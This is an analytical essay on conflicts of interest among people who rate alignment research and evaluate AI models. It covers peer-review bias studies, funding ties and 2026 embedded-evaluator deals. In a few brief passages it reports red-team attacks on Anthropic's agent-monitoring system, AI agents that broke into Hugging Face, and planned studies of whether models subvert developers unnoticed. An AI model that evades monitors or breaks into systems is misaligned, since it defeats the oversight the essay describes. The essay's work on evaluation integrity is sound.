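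A typing error in the manuscript gave Mahoney an extra test. The methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results covered twelve. Of the referees who read the favourable result, 25% (3 of 12) pointed out the problem, compared with 71% (10 of 14) of those who read the unfavourable one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large a little less than 5% of the time. Among referees who read mixed results, the pattern was reversed, with 54% catching the error when the discussion favoured behaviourism and 29% when it opposed it. That reversal could easily be due to chance, but it makes the first comparison less convincing.

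Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them. The referees agreed very little with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, their recommendations scored 0.30 and their judgements of the methods scored 0.03. The referees had predicted about 0.7 for both.

Emerson and colleagues later ran a larger trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary for science editors, reviewers who read a version reporting no difference between treatments found more errors, scored its methods lower and recommended it less often than reviewers who read a version with a positive finding. This supports Mahoney's observation that results change how people judge methods. But the reviewers may simply prefer positive findings, so the trial doesn't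 show that they were protecting their own work. That preference cannot explain Mahoney's main comparison, because both versions reported a clear effect and differed only in its direction.

### Reviewers who know more and lean more

Piotr's expertise and his stake come from the same work, so a panel that excluded him would also lose his knowledge, such as which detection results failed on larger models.

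Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured reviewers' knowledge and bias at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, where committees of scientists score grant applications. Li treated a committee member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's earlier work. Well-known applicants attract more citations and may also write better applications, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would be unfair. She instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, so if applicants cited by more permanent members do better, fame is an unlikely explanation.

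She also needed a measure of quality that did not depend on the committee, so she used citations to papers that applicants published on the topic of the application. She could count these even for applicants who got no grant, because scientists are usually already producing early results when they apply.

Her findings are easiest to follow as a straight line. Suppose the chance of funding is

*chance* = *a* + *b* × *quality*

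where *a* is the committee's general goodwill towards an application and *b* is how well it tells good applications from bad ones. Related reviewers raised both. An application of a given quality did better with them on the committee, which is the bias, and their committees were also more sensitive to quality, which is the expertise. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows the second effect as a steeper line for applicants whom reviewers had cited. For the first, Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, an article about the 2012 version of the study, gives an increase of about 3% in the chance of funding for each related permanent member.

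Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, meaning that the benefits are at least as large. In her 2012 and 2013 drafts, *Information, Bias, and Efficiency in Expert Evaluation* and *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, she wrote that they "tend to dominate". Either wording implies that a funder could make worse decisions by insisting on impartial reviewers.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because reviewers and applicants in the same area also cite each other and influence what their colleagues cite. Reviewers who seem skilled at spotting good projects may partly be skilled at predicting which projects their area will like. Raters of fuzzy alignment research face the same problem, and they also have to decide before any citations exist.

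The straight line also suggests using related raters to rank proposals on the same topic. If Piotr adds the same amount to every proposal on detecting deception, his bias cancels when he ranks those proposals against each other, leaving only his better judgement. The bias does not cancel when he compares them with proposals on another topic, which could matter for TASTE, where most benchmark pairs combined proposals on different questions. Nor does it cancel if he favours a particular approach to detection, because proposals on the same question can take different approaches.

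A small bias can also have effects that do not appear in any set of scores. Li told Love that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work. She told the American Economic Association that students may similarly decide not to enter a field that looks like a closed club. Alignment researchers could react the same way if most raters came from one school of thought.

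### When closeness lowers the score

Another well-known experiment seems to contradict Li. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university, hid the applicants' names, and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, forming 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. For each pair, they measured how far the proposal's subject lay from the evaluator's own publications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) likewise cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers with closer expertise were harsher.

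Boudreau and colleagues attribute specialists' lower scores to the way people with limited attention evaluate new ideas, not to private interests such as marking down competitors. They argue that a specialist notices more of a proposal's faults, while someone from a more distant field misses them and gives the proposal the benefit of the doubt.

*The Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) also found favouritism in reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*. It counted co-authors as one step apart, people who shared a co-author as two steps apart, and so on. Ratings rose by about 0.11 points on a 1-to-4 scale for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the work is valid, not how important or fashionable it is.

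Loyalty to friends explains at most part of this favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found it when they compared distant reviewers with very distant ones, neither of whom had much to gain from helping the authors. They suggest that people close together in the network belong to the same school of thought and share assumptions about what counts as sound work. If so, excluding co-authors from a panel would leave much of the favouritism in place.

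These findings can be reconciled if different kinds of closeness have different effects. Boudreau and colleagues hid the authors' identities and measured closeness of subject, which made evaluators harsher. Li, and Teplitskiy and colleagues, found that closeness made reviewers kinder, but their reviewers usually knew whose work they were reading. These two studies measured closeness by citations and co-authorship, which reflect personal contact and shared assumptions as well as subject. Mahoney hid the authors' identities and kept the subject fixed, and referees were harsher when the result contradicted the approach he assumed they held. The four studies also differ in field and task, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

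AI-written research removes one of these parts, because the system that wrote the proposal has no personal ties to the raters. A proposal based on a human's idea may still remind a rater of a colleague, however. If the account is right, raters would tend to be harsher on AI-written work in their own specialty and, within it, to prefer work that shares their assumptions. The harshness alone could distort comparisons between topics. If specialists rate the proposals on a technical topic and generalists rate everything else, the technical topic will receive lower scores even if its proposals are just as good.

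### Authors who grade an AI's attempt at their own question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose raters because they were close to the work. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the research question from an unpublished paper, which meant it could not look up the findings, and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's output. These raters have spent months on the question and can judge the answer in detail, but they have already chosen their own way of answering it.

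The study covered two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first paper's question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The second paper's question was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a model that predicts from tables of data is becoming less accurate. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The reviewers then filled in a conference review form.

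| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might prefer the approach they had taken in their own research, and might also be influenced by knowing that an AI wrote the paper. Reviewers can find it hard to put their own papers out of mind. In his published review of the work on personality traits, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute commented in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", and noted that he would not put this in a real review. His formal criticisms of the agent's choice of traits, circular measures and small datasets would apply whatever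 his own paper said.

The other reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, had a second tie. The agent claimed that its detector beat D3M, a method for noticing that a deployed model is getting worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, and Nguyen is one of its two joint first authors. That gave him a reason to dismiss the claim, but he called it "the only respectable result" in the agent's paper. He also objected that the agent had compared the methods only on artificial data and had rebuilt D3M itself when the original code was public. Both objections protect D3M, but a careful reviewer with no tie could have made them too. The agent's own AI reviewer had also complained about the rebuilt methods.

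His harshest criticism was of the agent's main conclusion. After a handful of failed attempts, the agent argued that no detector based on this kind of model's internal workings could do better than a general-purpose one. Nguyen and his co-authors had asked for a detector that exploits what is special about these models, so this conclusion, if correct, would undercut any paper that claimed to have built one. Nguyen agreed that the signals the agent tried do not work, which he said matched his own experience. But he objected that those few failures did not show that no detector could do better, and the agent's AI reviewer raised the same objection.

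Two of the organisers' arguments make reviewer bias a poor explanation for the rejections. The agent had to have AI systems review its drafts, and this self-review never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both final papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The exact scores are less certain, because the AI reviewers mostly gave a weak reject where the human experts gave a reject and a strong reject. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the AI reviews were too generous. The authors who gave the human scores may instead have been too strict, and two papers are too few to tell. Having the same authors grade a human researcher's attempt at their question would help show whether they are strict with anyone who tackles it differently.

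Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence any time soon, and that this could have influenced how they designed the study and read its results. They argue that no evaluation of this kind can be unbiased, since somebody has to choose the questions and interpret the agents' behaviour. They gave the agents generous budgets, refined the setup over several trial runs, and recorded predictions from twelve collaborators beforehand. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. They also published the reviews and invited sceptics to collaborate on later studies.

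These measures guard well against bias in the organisers, but less well against bias in the reviewers. Africa and Nguyen co-authored the study that reports their scores. Stephan Rabanser is on the core team, co-authored the paper on accuracy detection, and was one of the reviewers of the agents' papers. The study discloses all of this. However, the paper on accuracy detection was not yet public in August 2026, so Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's attempt at it, and outside experts could not yet grade the work that received the lowest score.

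### One researcher's ratings of 1,445 arguments

Raters can also have a stake in the arguments they rate. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset for testing whether AI models can tell good arguments from bad ones on topics such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the point it attacks is, how strongly it refutes that point, and how good it is overall. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the first release. Most of the same team, now at Redwood Research and working with Anthropic, described a larger release in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

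| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |

Cooper, the first author, rated about 99% of the critiques in both releases. The 1,461 critiques received 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 can have a second rating, and more than half have only one. This matters because engineers can use such ratings to build AI judges.

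The team also wrote some of the material. In the first release, Cooper and colleagues report that the long critiques they wrote themselves are "almost always strong". This may well be true, since experts who try to write a good critique often succeed, but the team itself judged the critiques to be strong. One of the position texts is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld, the second most active rater.

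Cooper and colleagues took several steps to keep the source of a critique from affecting its score. They hid the source during rating, although raters could see it for some early items. Raters scored each critique before seeing anyone else's score. Those who later discussed a disagreement in the validation test were told to change their scores only for reasons to do with the argument, and the dataset keeps the original scores. The team admits that hiding the source does not fully conceal it, because raters can often recognise a critique by an AI model, and the team's own long critiques have a distinctive style.

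The agreement figures are much better than TASTE's, though the tasks and measures differ. Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two sets of scores, where 0 means the sets are identical. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on 209 critiques, and two other raters' scores differed by 0.151 and 0.159 on smaller sets. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same sets.

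In a further test, four to six people rated each of 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Individuals differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the test, but the others usually did. Epoch AI reports that, for the 2026 release, the team expects a perfect judge to reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ratings, because the ratings are noisy.

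These figures suggest the noise is modest, but they are weak evidence about any bias the raters share. Four of the six people in the test now work on the same team, and their scores after a long discussion are not independent. The team recognises that other raters might give different results.

Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed, after discussion, about how strong the critique was. This bears directly on research agendas, and it supports the idea behind the dataset, that people can judge an argument more impartially than the question it belongs to. But where a critique relied on an appeal to intuition, the raters found that their own intuitions influenced their scores, and that those intuitions often matched their views on the question. In one such case, about whether a lack of money makes a person less free, Cooper gave the critique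 0.35 overall and three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78.

LMCA accounts for 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a score for comparing AI models. Another 20% comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Oesterheld wrote nearly all of them, and Cooper then checked them. Four-fifths of the index thus depends largely on two people's judgement. Cooper and colleagues leave out 130 questions about which decision theory a model favours, so that a model does not score higher for sharing their opinions. The remaining 20% needs less expert judgement, because it measures whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should not rate two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

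### Conflict or considered opinion?

Raters need opinions to be useful, and a strong opinion can justify a low score. Suppose Piotr thinks there is an 80% chance that models cannot hide the signals his method reads. He also thinks that 30% of experiments are flawed, that flawed experiments give the right answer half the time, and that sound ones give it 95% of the time. He should then put the chance that an experiment is flawed at 48% if it reports that models can hide the signals, and at 22% if it reports that they cannot. Mahoney's referees may have reasoned this way when they gave the same methods different scores.

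This defence has limits. Piotr's 80% may partly reflect his ten years of investment. The defence also doesn't justify accepting the paper he likes without scrutiny, since that paper still has a 22% chance of being flawed. People who use his rating may already have taken his beliefs into account, in which case his opinion counts twice. They would learn more from a separate score for the methods that keeps his expectations out as far as possible.

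One way to tell a conflict of interest from an opinion is to ask what the rater would lose, besides the opinion, if the work were right. Ines and Piotr expect the same of the technique, but only Piotr has published on it. If the paper that contradicts their expectations is right, both have to change their minds, but Piotr also loses citations, a grant application in progress and the subject of two students' theses. Differences in expectations like theirs were the largest cause of disagreement in TASTE. Ines and Piotr might give the paper the same score for the same reasons, but only Piotr has a conflict of interest. The same question also identifies a conflict when a rater would gain from the work being right.

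In the two AI cases, the answers vary from item to item. Viet Nguyen would lose a favourable comparison for D3M, but the loss would be modest because others will try to beat the method anyway. The members of Kirgis's team who have publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely would lose some credibility if agents began to produce excellent research on their own. Emery Cooper rated a critique of approval voting, an election system in which people can vote for several candidates, and has no obvious stake in it. Cooper would have a stake in a critique of a colleague's published position, so one label for each rater would be too crude.

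The test would flag almost every senior researcher in a small field, so its users would also need to ask how much each rater stands to lose. A result that undercuts a method from one of a rater's old papers matters less than one that undercuts an assumption behind most of their recent work.

Researchers could adapt Mahoney's experiment to test whether a stake changes scores beyond what opinion explains. An AI system can easily write two versions of a paper with the same methods and opposite results. If raters like Ines score the unwelcome version half a point lower and raters like Piotr score it more than a point lower, the extra gap is evidence that the stake matters. The two groups would need to be closely matched in their confidence in the approach, because the people who believe in it most strongly are also the most likely to build a career on it.

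## Funding ties and raters paid by an interested party

Leila's tie is to the foundation that provides most of her non-profit's budget. She knows who will decide on her next grant and which approach to AI safety they prefer, and that is enough to influence her ratings without anyone there threatening her.

### How money reaches an outside rater

Raters can receive money in several ways, some of which don't look like payment. The size of the sum often matters less than who could withdraw it and whether an unwelcome rating might lead them to do so.

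| Route | Who could withdraw it | Could the verdict prompt that? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each rating | The client | Hardly, if the client fixes the fee in advance and pays it whatever the score |
| Repeat contracts | The client | Yes, and the client need not give a reason for going elsewhere |
| Grant | A foundation or public agency, usually at renewal | Yes, if the funder sees the rating before it decides |
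| Fellowship | The programme, its sponsors or a mentor | Yes, mainly through an extension or a reference |
| Compute credits | The developer or cloud company that gives them, sometimes at any time | Yes |
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer | Yes, and nobody else can supply it |
| Prospect of a job | A future employer | Yes, and the rater may never find out |

A fixed fee gives a rater little reason to favor either verdict, and TASTE seems to have paid its raters this way. The hope of more work gives a rater more reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer commissions four reports a year from an evaluator at $20,000 each. If a critical report would cut the chance of another year's work from 90% to 70%, it would cost the evaluator $16,000 in expected income, which is most of the fee for that report.

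Grants and credits also differ, even when they are worth the same. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, and a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources it ran on never achieved more than partial independence. This follows in part from their definition of independence, which includes being able to continue from one model release to the next. But they also describe how researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure avoid findings that might jeopardize their later access, even when no one censors them.

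Model access is probably the hardest of these benefits to replace. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

However, raters who depend on a developer for access sometimes still criticize it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received non-public material from Anthropic to review part of the company's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic has kept dealing with METR and was discussing further work with it in September 2026. This is only one case, and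 METR is unusually well known, so dropping it would attract attention in a way that dropping a freelance rater would not.

### Who funds alignment research

Much of the philanthropic money for alignment research has come from two sources. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants largely on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

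Both donors have also invested in Anthropic, which named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021. Press reports in 2025 said that Moskovitz had moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers.

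Public funds may also contain developers' money. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a large investor in Anthropic.

None of this shows which way a grant-holder would lean. A foundation set up to reduce the risks of AI may welcome a paper that exposes a danger, while a reassuring paper would be better for the value of its donor's shares. The foundation's staff may also never discuss those shares. But concentrated funding does make it riskier for a researcher to displease a funder. If ten foundations of similar size supported Leila's field, losing one would be a nuisance, but if two support most of it, a researcher who loses one has few other places to apply.

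People can also disagree about whether a distant tie through a funder counts as a conflict of interest. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, some critics doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to Anthropic's investors and staff. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both claims can be true, since an investor in a company need not be one of its executives.

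### Industry sponsorship in medicine

Medicine has the most evidence on whether funding sources affect research conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, last updated in 2017, covers 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. A ratio above 1 means that a feature was more common in the manufacturers' studies.

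| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from inadequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 60% of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80% of the manufacturers' studies did. The result on harms is too uncertain to show anything.

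Poor methods do not explain the gap. The manufacturers' studies did better on blinding, and Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the studies randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. A sponsor can still influence a result in ways these checks miss, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug.

The comparison is observational, so sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work. That would explain the favourable results better than it explains the fourth row, where conclusions that the study's own results did not support were more common in manufacturers' studies. The fourth row is also the finding closest to a rater's work, because it concerns how people interpret evidence they already have. But a drug trial's sponsor may design the trial, hold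 the data and help write the paper. A rater's funder has that control only if it also produced the work, as a developer does when it pays outsiders to rate papers by its own AI system.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran one of the few experiments that changed who pays a judge and then checked the judgements. The judges were pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the results are in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

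Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For two years, the researchers and the state regulator ran a different system at a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

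Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter in the air, but according to the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

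Some audit firms in the experiment worked for plants in both groups, and they too reported more accurately under the new terms, so the improvement did not come simply from bringing in more honest firms. But every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment, a flat fee and repeat measurements together, so the results don't show how well any one of these would work alone. The repeat measurements may have caused most of the improvement. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which allows a rough comparison of the two years, but auditors may also have changed their behaviour as they got used to the system.

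This matters for research ratings because only some of the Gujarat reforms can be applied to them. A developer or funder could already assign raters at random and pay them from a pool. But repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses need a true value to compare against, such as a chimney's actual emissions. For a vague research proposal, a second rater only adds another opinion, and paying raters for agreement would reward them for guessing what others think. If the checks were what made Gujarat's auditors honest, pooled payment alone may achieve much less for alignment research.

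### FrontierMath

AI research has had its own dispute over undisclosed funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The first version of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated the paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

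Many contributors learned of the arrangement only afterwards. In January 2025 a comment on the LessWrong forum claimed that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part had they known.

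Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. A contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions, except for about 50 problems whose solutions Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material.

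Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and data access. It also ran its own tests, and in April 2025 it found that OpenAI's public release of o3 solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the public model was a different version that used less computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

OpenAI's funding could hardly have biased mathematicians who did not know about it. But the secrecy denied them an informed choice about taking part, and it left readers without a reason to wait for an independent test. Alignment raters could be in the same position if a contractor recruited them without naming its client. They could not declare a conflict they did not know about, so their disclosures would not reveal it to outsiders.

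### Current rules on independence

Most recent rules concern evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models and a developer's safeguards. Their work overlaps with rating research. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to stress-test new alignment techniques, some of which AI systems may have developed, and judge whether the techniques will still work on more capable models.

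The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an independent evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, have enough time and computing power, and control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. Kalkar and colleagues cite a rule from the same source that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

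In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter stating that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Charnock and colleagues adopt similar minimum conditions and add that evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.

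Charnock and colleagues also match measures to particular risks, borrowing from nuclear inspection, banking supervision and auditing. For disclosure, they point to American audit firms, which must describe relevant relationships in writing before they accept a client and every year afterwards. A cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the developer reduces the temptation to please a future employer. Rotating evaluators between reviews keeps them from growing too close to the staff, though each new team has to learn the developer's systems.

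Kalkar and colleagues think the way evaluators are paid is a more basic problem. They compare the current market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could try another. Shopping for a verdict this way, like seeking second opinions inside a company, can let unsafe systems through even if nobody is biased. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their errors are independent, a developer that publishes only the best verdict has a 49% chance of getting a pass.

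Under one proposal, developers would pay mandatory fees into a fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund, and an oversight body would check a sample of their work. Evaluators would receive nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more faults, and could not sell the same company advice on how to fix its problems. The scheme closely resembles the Gujarat treatment, including its checks. Several of its designers work at organisations active in AI evaluation, which could benefit from such a fund. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, though the argument about credit ratings does not depend on them.

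Three state laws passed in 2026 deal with independence, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise their main provisions.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 (September) | Organisations that want the state to designate them as independent verifiers | Evidence of "expertise, independence, and documented methods"; developers need not use them |
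| California AB 1405 (September) | AI auditors | Registration with the state by 2029 |

Of the three laws, only the Illinois one requires developers to undergo an audit. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring developers to "annually retain a third party", which appears to let the developer choose and pay the auditor. "Financially independent" therefore can't mean that the auditor receives no money from the developer. It may rule out owning shares in the developer or doing other business with it, while still allowing the auditor to hope to be hired again next year. Before the experiment, Gujarat also required outside audits and let the plants choose and pay the auditors.

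Nearly all of these rules target money from the developer. Leila's money comes from a foundation, so the main protection against her conflict is a duty to disclose it.

### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved.

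On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

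Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, and AFP adds that METR was discussing a role that it would fund itself.

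Accenture seems to fail one of the conditions in the researchers' letter, which appeared on the same day. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025, press release). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its business with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the coming year. A harsh report could therefore threaten far more than an evaluation fee. Accenture will not necessarily be lenient, though, because it also has clients who want to know whether Claude is safe, and its new evaluation business could suffer if it missed something serious.

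The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would reserve a right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports and would redact only confidential information.

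An approval right is worrying even if a developer never uses it to block a report. An evaluator who knows the client must approve the text may leave out a criticism that seems likely to delay it, and without a redaction, readers would not know anything was missing. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that new firms need time to learn how its models work. That would justify checking their facts but not approving their conclusions. New firms also have the least standing to object to the rule.

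OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, far more than either of METR's earlier visits. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice if the models tried. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

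Under one term, Apollo cannot publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Staff may also be wary of talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

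In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the deal falls short of Altman's pledge. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI is giving each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the task. Mowshowitz's reading seems fair, though OpenAI calls this a first phase and could extend it.

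Both companies have acted, but their choices have different weaknesses. Anthropic's first evaluator has a large commercial tie to the company. OpenAI picked specialist evaluators but gave them narrower access than it had promised. Each developer chose its evaluators and negotiated the terms, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also observes. Neither arrangement resembles the random assignment used in Gujarat.

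### If nearly everyone has a tie

Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer, taken its money or trained in a programme it sponsors could leave too few raters. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Suppose 40 people can competently judge a new method for monitoring AI agents, and 30 of them have some past tie to a developer. A ban would leave ten, who might all depend on the same two foundations for funding.

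Charnock and colleagues accept the objection. They call a blanket exclusion impractical and undesirable, and conclude that proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts are likely to matter most. For example, someone who left a developer five years ago and owns no shares in it could disclose this and still rate its work. Someone who still holds shares or is applying for a job there might rate only other developers' work.

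Disclosure is a reasonable answer for ties that differ from person to person, because users of the ratings can compare people who have a tie with people who don't. It works less well for a tie that nearly everyone has. If 35 of the 40 raters depend on one funder, their disclosures will be nearly identical, and the remaining five are too few for a useful comparison. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other socially and belong to similar schools of thought about the risks of AI. A disclosure form that asks only about money would not record either of these.

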